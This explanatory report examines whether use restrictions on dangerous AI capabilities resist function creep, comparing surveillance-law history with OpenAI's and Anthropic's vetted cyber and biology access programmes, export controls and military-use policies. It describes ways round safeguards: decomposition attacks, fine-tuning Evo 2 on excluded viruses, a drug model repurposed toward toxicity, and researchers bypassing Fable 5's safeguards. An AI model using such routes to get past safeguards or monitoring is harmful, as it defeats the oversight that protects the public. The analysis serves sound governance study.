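# Do use restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities survive function creep?

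## What function creep is, and how access to dangerous AI is restricted

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to uses beyond those for which people set it up and accepted it. In a typical case, a legislature creates a database for one narrow purpose, and police, tax offices or employers later use it for several others. In 2026, the same concern applies to AI models that can find flaws in software or help with dangerous biology. AI companies give the least restricted versions of these models only to users they have vetted, for purposes they have approved. These schemes are too new to show whether such limits last. The best evidence available is the history of fingerprint databases, DNA databases and telephone interception, which have had comparable limits for much longer.

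*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, gives an everyday example of function creep. A company installs a system to control who may enter its grounds, and managers later use it to track attendance.

### Koops's definition

Writers used the term "function creep" for years without defining it. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops counted hundreds of publications a year that mentioned function creep and none that analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the proper activity of a system that processes data.

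"Transformative" means that the system changes in kind. An entry system that covers twice as many doors has only grown, while one that managers use to discipline latecomers has become a different kind of system. "Imperceptibly" means that the people affected do not notice the change, because each step looks like a little more of the same. Koops describes this as a non-linear change that looks linear. "Contestable" follows from the other two terms, since the change deserved a debate that never took place. The definition also assumes a "proper activity", an accepted account of what the system is for.

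Innovation also gives systems new uses, but few people object to it as such. An earlier version of Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep* argues that function creep causes concern both because of the change itself and because nobody has sufficiently recognised it as a change that needs discussion. The term is pejorative for that reason. Koops observes that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth. A critic who uses the word is demanding the discussion that has been missing.

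European data protection law addresses function creep through purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle on grounds of national security. Kornweitz's more basic objection is that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems normally work, and calling it an exception hides the question of who chose the original purpose. This seems right about general-purpose AI models, which have no single proper use to depart from. The objection is weaker against access schemes, because a company that admits only certain users for certain work has written down a purpose, even if the underlying model has none, and an outsider can check whether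 the company still keeps to it.

### How limits drift

Drift is a broader term than function creep and covers any change in a limit from its original form, noticed or not. The broader term is useful because a system can change considerably while its official purpose stays the same, and the idea of function creep misses such changes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) also identifies this gap. A limit can drift in four respects: who has access, for what purposes, to what contents, and under what conditions.

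Swedish surveillance law has changed in all four ways. Markus Naarttijärvi, who traced its development from 1945 onwards, summarises the history in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency collect data from the fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After a public backlash, the government barred the police and the security service from directing that collection, but in 2013 both gained the power to do so. This changed the system's purposes as well as its users, because a system justified by foreign threats now also served police interests.

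The contents of call records changed without any new rule. In the 1960s the records showed which numbers someone had dialled from a landline, whereas mobile phone records show where a person is from minute to minute. Legislators still repeated, almost word for word, the earlier assessment that such records were much less sensitive than the calls themselves.

Function creep is easiest to overlook when it loosens the conditions for using a power. A 2007 act allowed preventive surveillance only where there were "particular reasons to assume" that the person would commit certain serious crimes. Officials found this standard hard to meet. From 2015 a "significant risk" was enough, and the threshold was even lower for people linked to a suspect organisation, though the law's aim had not changed. Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks" and thinks they attract less public interest than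 new powers because they are so technical.

Limits change in five ways. The most obvious is open amendment, in which whoever made the rule publicly rewrites it, as the Swedish parliament did. Another is reinterpretation, in which the wording stays the same but is read to cover more, as happened with the phone records.

Quiet breach means people with access go beyond the rule and nobody stops them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists credential sharing among the hazards of vetted access, because a verified researcher can lend a colleague their login.

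Technical bypass defeats the restriction mechanism itself. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

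The remaining route is compulsion, where a court or government orders a change. Such an order can tighten or loosen a limit. Sweden let police agencies authorise their own access to stored phone records until 2019, when it moved that decision to prosecutors after a ruling by the EU's highest court. In AI, the US government has used an export control directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models.

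### What makes a capability dangerous and dual-use

An AI capability is dangerous if it lets people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, or lets them do serious harm faster and more cheaply. It is dual-use if the same capability also serves legitimate work. Most capabilities that companies now restrict are both dangerous and dual-use.

Software flaws are the clearest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can exploit, for instance to take control of a computer. Defenders and attackers both have to find the mistake before they can repair or exploit it, and the search is the same for both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from either. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partner organisations used its model Claude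 Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months, and an attacker with the same model could have found mostly the same flaws.

In biology, even a single question can have both beneficial and harmful uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone trying to make a virus that antibodies miss. A model would probably refuse to explain how to help a virus escape the immune system, but an attacker can split that request into mundane questions and ask them one at a time, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Whole systems can also be repurposed for harm. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers told to maximise toxicity instead of minimising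 it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

How much AI helps a would-be attacker in biology is less settled. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The evidence of danger is therefore stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons.

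A filter that reads only the request cannot identify who is asking. Wybitul shows that it will err both ways, refusing legitimate researchers and answering attackers, and that asking users to explain themselves in the chat does not help because anyone can invent an explanation. A developer that cannot tell users apart can only release the capability to everyone or withhold it from everyone, a choice that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls the dual-use dilemma. Companies have responded with use-restricted access. It comes in three kinds, and most schemes combine them.

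### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model through a service its developer controls, without handing over the model itself. Shevlane (2022) proposed the idea in *Structured Access*. AI researchers had been debating which models and code to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane, then at Oxford, argued that this was the wrong choice to focus on, because no amount of technical information would allow only beneficial uses. Microsoft researchers had tried a compromise with the chatbot DialoGPT, which they released without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

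Shevlane's alternative was to give people limited use of the capability, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building, through two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or procedural, such as vetting applicants and turning some away. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. In an early example, OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and decided sensitive ones case by case.

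The developer enforces structured access and can see every account, request and answer if it chooses to look. It can block a user, cap the number of requests or withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Almost all of this depends on the model staying on the developer's servers, since Shevlane found no way for a developer to monitor a copy running on someone else's machine. Even then, the developer cannot see what a user does with an answer. Some customers also have arrangements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, and others use the model through another firm's platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access to the company's more permissive models may be limited in such cases, because the company knows less about the user and the purpose. The post is about a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with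 fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for cybersecurity.

Some researchers want to build the restriction into the model. Wybitul proposed storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate module that would work only for authorised users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* has since tested a method for isolating capabilities, including virology and cybersecurity, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are very small by commercial standards.

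Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it. Where no outside body sets the rules, though, structured access strongly limits users but does not limit the developer, which can allow function creep by relaxing the rules as quickly as it can revoke a capability.

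### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish a customer's identity, and sometimes their intentions, before providing a service. Governments imposed them on banks to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests similar vetting for people who want access to a model with dual-use capabilities, alongside a policy on which uses qualify. Wybitul proposes stricter checks for riskier material, with an ordinary identity check, costing under two dollars a user, for moderately sensitive material and a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive.

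The service provider enforces the restrictions. This may be the AI developer or a cloud company that rents out computing power. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. For riskier customers, they could adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's ultimate owners.

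A KYC check shows a person's name, employer and stated purpose when they seek access. Knowing what they do afterwards requires monitoring their use. *BioTIER* adds that intent is much harder to verify than identity, and that applicants can fake credentials. An insider with a real laboratory job would pass the check. OpenAI concedes the point in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for one of its vetted programmes, which asks for identification and a professional use case but does not promise to prevent all misuse.

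The checks also exclude legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates, and they tie real names to sensitive questions, which Wybitul recognises as a surveillance risk. A register of who asked what about pathogens is the sort of database that other agencies come to want, so a KYC scheme meant to prevent one kind of drift could itself be put to new uses.

### Licensed-use restrictions

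A licensed-use restriction is a contract or licence term that forbids named uses of a model. Shevlane treated licences as a separate, legal method that developers could combine with technical controls. The licensor enforces the term by ending the contract or going to court, but has to learn of a breach from an audit, a leak, a journalist or the customer.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use such models offline, outside any oversight. A licence is unlikely to restrain a criminal, though it may still restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation.

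A contract restricts use more effectively when the licensor also controls where the data or model is used. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes this arrangement for hazardous biological data used to train AI. Researchers would sign an agreement binding them to approved, public-interest projects. They would then bring their code to a secure facility that monitors their work and releases only outputs that have passed a risk check. Trusted access programmes are similar, since OpenAI holds vetted users to its ordinary usage policies and also runs the servers.

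### Judging whether a limit held

A fingerprint database and a model licence have little in common on the surface. Five questions make their histories comparable:

1. What did the first rule allow and forbid?
2. When did it first move?
3. Who pushed for the change?
4. What did a breach cost whoever committed it?
5. Did anyone ever restore the limit?

The wording of the first rule matters because a vague rule lets use expand a long way without anyone breaking it. When OpenAI announced its cyber programme, it said it expected the programme to evolve, which is honest but gives outsiders less to hold the company to. The consequences of a breach also matter, since a rule that people can break without any depends entirely on their goodwill.

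Some changes in access are planned. When Anthropic launched its restricted programme in April 2026, it did not intend to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. But in the launch statement, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, it said its eventual goal was to let users deploy models of that class safely and at scale, once better safeguards existed. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and explained why. This is drift in who has access, but it is not creep on Koops's definition, because the company announced the change, gave reasons and left outsiders free to object.

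Even an openly announced change can be function creep. Sweden passed its surveillance laws openly. In 1989 an official committee found it "hardly thinkable" to extend the loose standards of the terrorism act to serious crime in general. In 2007 the government pointed to existing powers over foreigners awaiting deportation as proof that wider preventive surveillance was nothing new. Naarttijärvi found that governments presented each step after the first as unexceptional. It therefore matters whether the original conditions still apply after the widening. Anthropic wrote in June that general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A general release with those safeguards in place would carry out the plan, but dropping the condition without discussing it would be creep, even if the company announced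 the release prominently.

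## Vetted access to hacking-capable models at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began offering vetted access for security work in February 2026, and Anthropic started a narrower scheme in April. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, one of which was open to the general public. By December both companies had admitted many more users and rewritten their conditions several times.

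### How OpenAI admits a user

OpenAI launched its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. Before they can start the identity check, they need a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

OpenAI runs the check through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. This adds to the identity data that others may later want to reuse. OpenAI then makes the decision, and says it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity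 more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval, and support staff cannot overturn a refusal.

An organisation's administrator submits one application describing the security work the organisation wants to do. After approval, the administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects. Daybreak is still off by default, so these users get the ordinary safeguards unless they switch it on for a request.

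Blue makes OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Red adds models trained specifically for security and is meant for work such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with access at the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

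OpenAI has been stricter with its newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red, and organisations can call it only from registered internet addresses. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users fewer refusals on the older GPT-6 Astra, so these restrictions may loosen as the models age.

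OpenAI continues to monitor vetted users with classifiers, smaller automated systems that look for signs of abuse and can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. The rules forbid users from testing any system they neither own nor have permission to test, from sharing or selling their access, and from building it into a product for customers.

OpenAI can't easily check whether a user has permission to attack a company's server, because the request looks much the same either way. It makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope. OpenAI acknowledged when it published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that widening access responsibly would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

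To protect vetted accounts from theft, OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential, that stays on a physical device, so that a thief cannot copy it or obtain it through a fake login page. In May OpenAI required only Advanced Account Security, and only from individuals using its most permissive models. In July it extended that requirement to all individual members and added the hardware key, with a deadline of 1 September, but its current guide gives existing users until 1 October. Anyone who does not comply returns to ordinary access, and anyone who later removes the key has to repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of readmission. The rule makes it much harder for a stranger to take over a vetted account, but it does not stop a vetted user who means harm.

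### Governments and security firms in OpenAI's programme

OpenAI first named participating organisations in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The list included large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security firms such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to two government testing bodies, one American and one British, so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

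Days later OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defence staff. It also briefed members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

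That changed in September, when OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price. They can also request Red. The offer came with a wider agreement that made some 23 million public-sector workers eligible for OpenAI's products. OpenAI justified the cyber access by the need to defend emergency services, utilities and other critical systems. But the offer covers government bodies regardless of what they do, so a sheriff's office appears to qualify as readily as a water utility.

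The ban on serving customers also now has an exception, though it still applies to ordinary members. Under the partner scheme in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco can use the restricted models in products and services for their own clients. The clients benefit from the results without getting direct access to the models.

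### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. The Bloomberg report *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the programme as invite-only. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* lists Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia among the nearly 50 launch partners.

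Anthropic said in its launch statement, quoted by Willison, that partners would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their "foundational systems". It expected them to do penetration testing, so the programme included authorised attacks from the start. Anthropic's own tests show why it was cautious. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

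For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The about 150 new members were in over 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. The Financial Times, cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

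Soon afterwards Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers passed cybersecurity and biology requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Only the safeguards keep public users from the restricted capability, so a way around them would give those users access to it.

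### Anthropic's verification programmes

Most organisations now apply through the Cyber Verification Program. It originally covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. In October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which it sets out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
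|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the programme's terms.

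Red Team Access also requires evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found. An in-house team needs proof that its employer runs a security programme and evidence of the testers' skill, such as professional certificates. It must also confirm that someone with authority over each target approves the test in advance. This is a form of prior authorisation, but it comes from the system's owner, who may be the tester's own employer.

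Anthropic also asks applicants to declare that they have certain security controls, so it relies partly on their word. For Red Team Access, these controls include company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Other limits are technical. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console has more users than permitted, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

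Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. In an earlier October version of the *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it would move existing Glasswing members to this tier without approving them again for current models. In the same version, it promised more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might pass the capability on or use it for something else. It also listed the risk that someone could force an organisation to give up its access. Few of the schemes' other rules address the risks of function creep so directly.

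Every tier still forbids some uses, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and damage to physical systems. Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default. A firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval for each service. In early October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for customer products, but it now accepts them for defensive products whose users can neither instruct the model nor see its raw output.

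### From cybersecurity to life sciences

Fable's safeguards also block professional biology and drug-development requests, so Anthropic created a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Anthropic wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that researchers would get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, while all its other safeguards stayed on. IntuitionLabs, a vendor writing about the model, described the programme as invite-only. By the release of Mythos 5.2, researchers could apply.

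Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on protein design, which is useful for making drugs. The model designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Anthropic vets these users because it also treats advanced biology as a weapons risk.

Approval for security work changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester is still subject to the biology restrictions. OpenAI runs a separate biology programme and limits each customer to the research described in that customer's approved application.

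### The 30-day data rule and its exceptions

Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their requests or the model's answers.

Anthropic at first excluded organisations with zero data retention from vetted access, stating in its *Cyber Use Case* application form that they were not currently eligible. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, customers using its developer service could get round this by creating a separate workspace with retention turned on. Now an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero retention and still use all the models in the cyber programme for its own internal work.

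Anthropic intends to replace the exemption with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will store the data on cloud systems that the customer controls and run automated monitoring there. Anthropic says this will let it detect and respond to misuse while giving customers the privacy of zero retention. By default, though, the customer will carry out any human review. That could work well against a rogue employee, but it is less reassuring if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the reviewers will work for it.

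Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires human review of automated warnings, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which customers can use Claude, does not yet support such review. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that have a retention exemption.

Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. A customer with zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

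### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

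Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the company could not check its users' nationality, so it could not exclude only foreigners. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A company can enforce a limit only if it knows the relevant facts about its users, and Anthropic had not designed its checks for the limit the government imposed.

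Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, complied but objected. It said the weakness was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. It also argued that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to such workarounds, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

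On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and ITPro reported that they were US organisations. About 200 firms had been in Glasswing earlier that month. Anthropic had chosen those members, but the government approved the list of those who could return. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

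On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would initially give its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework in which developers could offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The GPT-5.6 request went further because it gave the government a say in who those partners were.

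The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for current and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

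Anthropic also said it would give the government broader early access to models that could affect national security, and share information about misuse. It added a classifier to block the workaround in most cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also block some harmless requests.

The controls had lasting effects. At the start of June, Anthropic had been inviting members from more than 15 countries, but when it later launched Mythos 5.1, it initially offered the model only to US organisations. It said it was coordinating with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

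### Changes to access in 2026

The table lists the main changes and the purpose or reason given for each. "Wider" means that more people could use a model or that users could do more with it, and "tighter" means the opposite.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Change | Direction | Stated purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, with an invite-only level for more permissive models | Start | Speed up cyber defence and get the best tools to defenders first |
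| 7 April | Anthropic | Gave about 50 Glasswing partners Mythos Preview | Start | Find and fix flaws in important software |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Expanded to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber | Wider | Make defensive tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse |
| 16 April | OpenAI | Gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and UK government testers | Wider | Evaluate capabilities and safeguards |
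| 7 May | OpenAI | Previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work | Wider | Help those who secure critical infrastructure |
| 1 June | OpenAI | Required stronger account security from individuals using the most permissive models | Tighter | Protect accounts with greater access |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Invited about 150 more organisations to Glasswing | Wider | Protect systems on which very large numbers of people depend |
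| Early June | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public with cyber and biology safeguards | Wider | Make the model safe for general use |
| 12 June | US government | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter | National security |
| 26 June | US government | Let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Wider | Progress in reducing the risks |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government | Tighter | Government request |
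| 30 June | US government | Withdrew the controls on both models | Wider | Anthropic's commitments on security and cooperation |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Introduced the Blue and Red tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Wider | Equip defenders before attackers use AI at scale |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Expanded the scheme letting partners use restricted models for clients | Wider | Reach organisations through their security providers |
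| August | Anthropic | Enrolled the first life scientists | Wider | Support life sciences research |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Added Mythos 5 to its own code-scanning product and announced plans for partners' products | Wider | Give more defenders the results without direct access |
| Late August to early October | Anthropic | Let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws | Wider | Help people improve software security |
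| 10 September | OpenAI | Promised Blue access to every verified US government body | Wider | Defend public services and critical systems |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Deadline for existing individual users to have a hardware key | Tighter | Protect vetted accounts |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Opened three tiers of cyber access, including Mythos | Wider | Let verified professionals do advanced security work |
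| 15 December, planned | Anthropic | Will require stronger logins and end the use of API keys for Defense Access | Tighter | Reduce the risk of stolen access |

API keys are the passwords that programs use to call a model, and someone who steals one can use the access it carries.

### Misuse, revocations and audits

The two companies' announcements and programme rules give no figures for rejected applications, users removed for misuse, or breaches by vetted users. Neither company publishes an independent audit of what vetted users did. The same documents report no case of an outsider gaining access through a vetted account, but this is weak evidence that the limits have held, because the companies control most of the information about their customers' conduct.

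OpenAI has disclosed one group of revocations. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply. It did not say how many users lost access, what the fault was or whether anyone had obtained access improperly.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving clients without approval is one ground for removal. Losing access would hurt a security company that relies on the models, but it might come too late to stop someone who needed only one exploit.

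Outside evaluators' tests of the models and their safeguards are useful, but they do not show how customers behave. This outside testing may also be narrowing. ITPro has reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

### Planned widening or drift

Much of the growth in users was planned. In April OpenAI said it wanted to make defensive tools available to legitimate users "large and small", and that it did not think it should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Both companies also expected rivals to release similar models soon, some of them open-weight, which gave them a reason to move quickly. *Bringing the cybersecurity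 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Anthropic's goal had "always been to expand", and the company's April statement supports this.

The move into life sciences also fits the original plan reasonably well. Anthropic said at launch that it eventually wanted people to use Mythos-class models for purposes beyond cybersecurity. It then set up a separate programme instead of letting security customers use their existing approval for biology work.

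Still, a plan to widen access as far as is safe allows almost any expansion unless the company also says what "safe" requires. Anthropic's one condition for general access was robust safeguards. It still lacked them when it expanded Glasswing on 2 June, and within ten days it had released Fable 5 to the public.

This did not plainly break the condition, since Fable 5 blocked the cyber work that worried Anthropic. Fable 5.1 is a harder case because Anthropic let the public use it to find software flaws, an ability that was a main reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic still blocked its use for writing exploits. To support the release, the company cited its own tests and outside ones, which had found no critical-severity way around the safeguards. It said the same of Fable 5, which the government had considered unsafe enough to shut off. Anthropic may be right about both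 models, but it was judging for itself whether it had met its own condition.

Vetted users can also get the models to do more than before. When OpenAI launched its programme, it gave stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that it trained its models to refuse. By June it listed exploit development and other authorised offensive testing among the permitted uses. In August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that gets past a Mac's password protections and decrypts Chrome cookies, which can let someone into another person's accounts. The previous cyber model had refused. A penetration tester with permission could have a good reason to want this tool, but a thief could use it too. OpenAI still forbids credential theft, but enforcement now relies less on the model refusing requests and more on checking who the user is.

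Anthropic's programme also covers future models, so a security team approved in October can expect access to more capable systems, even though neither the team nor Anthropic yet knows what those systems will be able to do. This resembles the case of the Swedish phone records, which became more revealing while the rules for obtaining them stayed the same. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is a better safeguard, because it requires a new decision when the capability changes.

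## Military use and the limits in AI licences and contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor much of what their vetted security customers do. Developers monitor compliance with most limits on AI models far less closely. A developer writes an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model, and makes it binding through its terms of service or the model's licence. Military use is the best test so far of how long such terms last, because several developers once restricted it and a very powerful customer wanted the restrictions removed.

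### Acceptable use policies and their enforcement

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by the Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The Technology Innovation Institute's policy for its Falcon 180B model banned little more than harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people, while Stability AI's listed over 45 prohibited uses. Six developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, explicitly banned content related to weapons, and five restricted surveillance to some extent.

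Klyman cites a 2023 Stanford index of 10 leading developers, all of which published what they allowed and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. This gap in disclosure has not closed. OpenAI and Anthropic still do not publish how many users they remove from their cyber programmes.

A developer's published policy may also not apply to every customer. Klyman points out that a weapons manufacturer could negotiate its own contract with a developer. Regulators and the public might then still believe that the published ban applied to the manufacturer. The EU's AI Act does not solve this. It requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but it does not require them to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use.

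### How developers loosened their military limits

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. OpenAI then replaced these bans with a shorter instruction not to "harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to make the policy clearer. After the news site The Intercept pointed out the missing ban, OpenAI explained that it wanted to permit some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency. This comes close to function creep as Koops defines it, because a change presented as a clarification let armies use the models for anything short of weapons or harm, when previously they could not use them at all.

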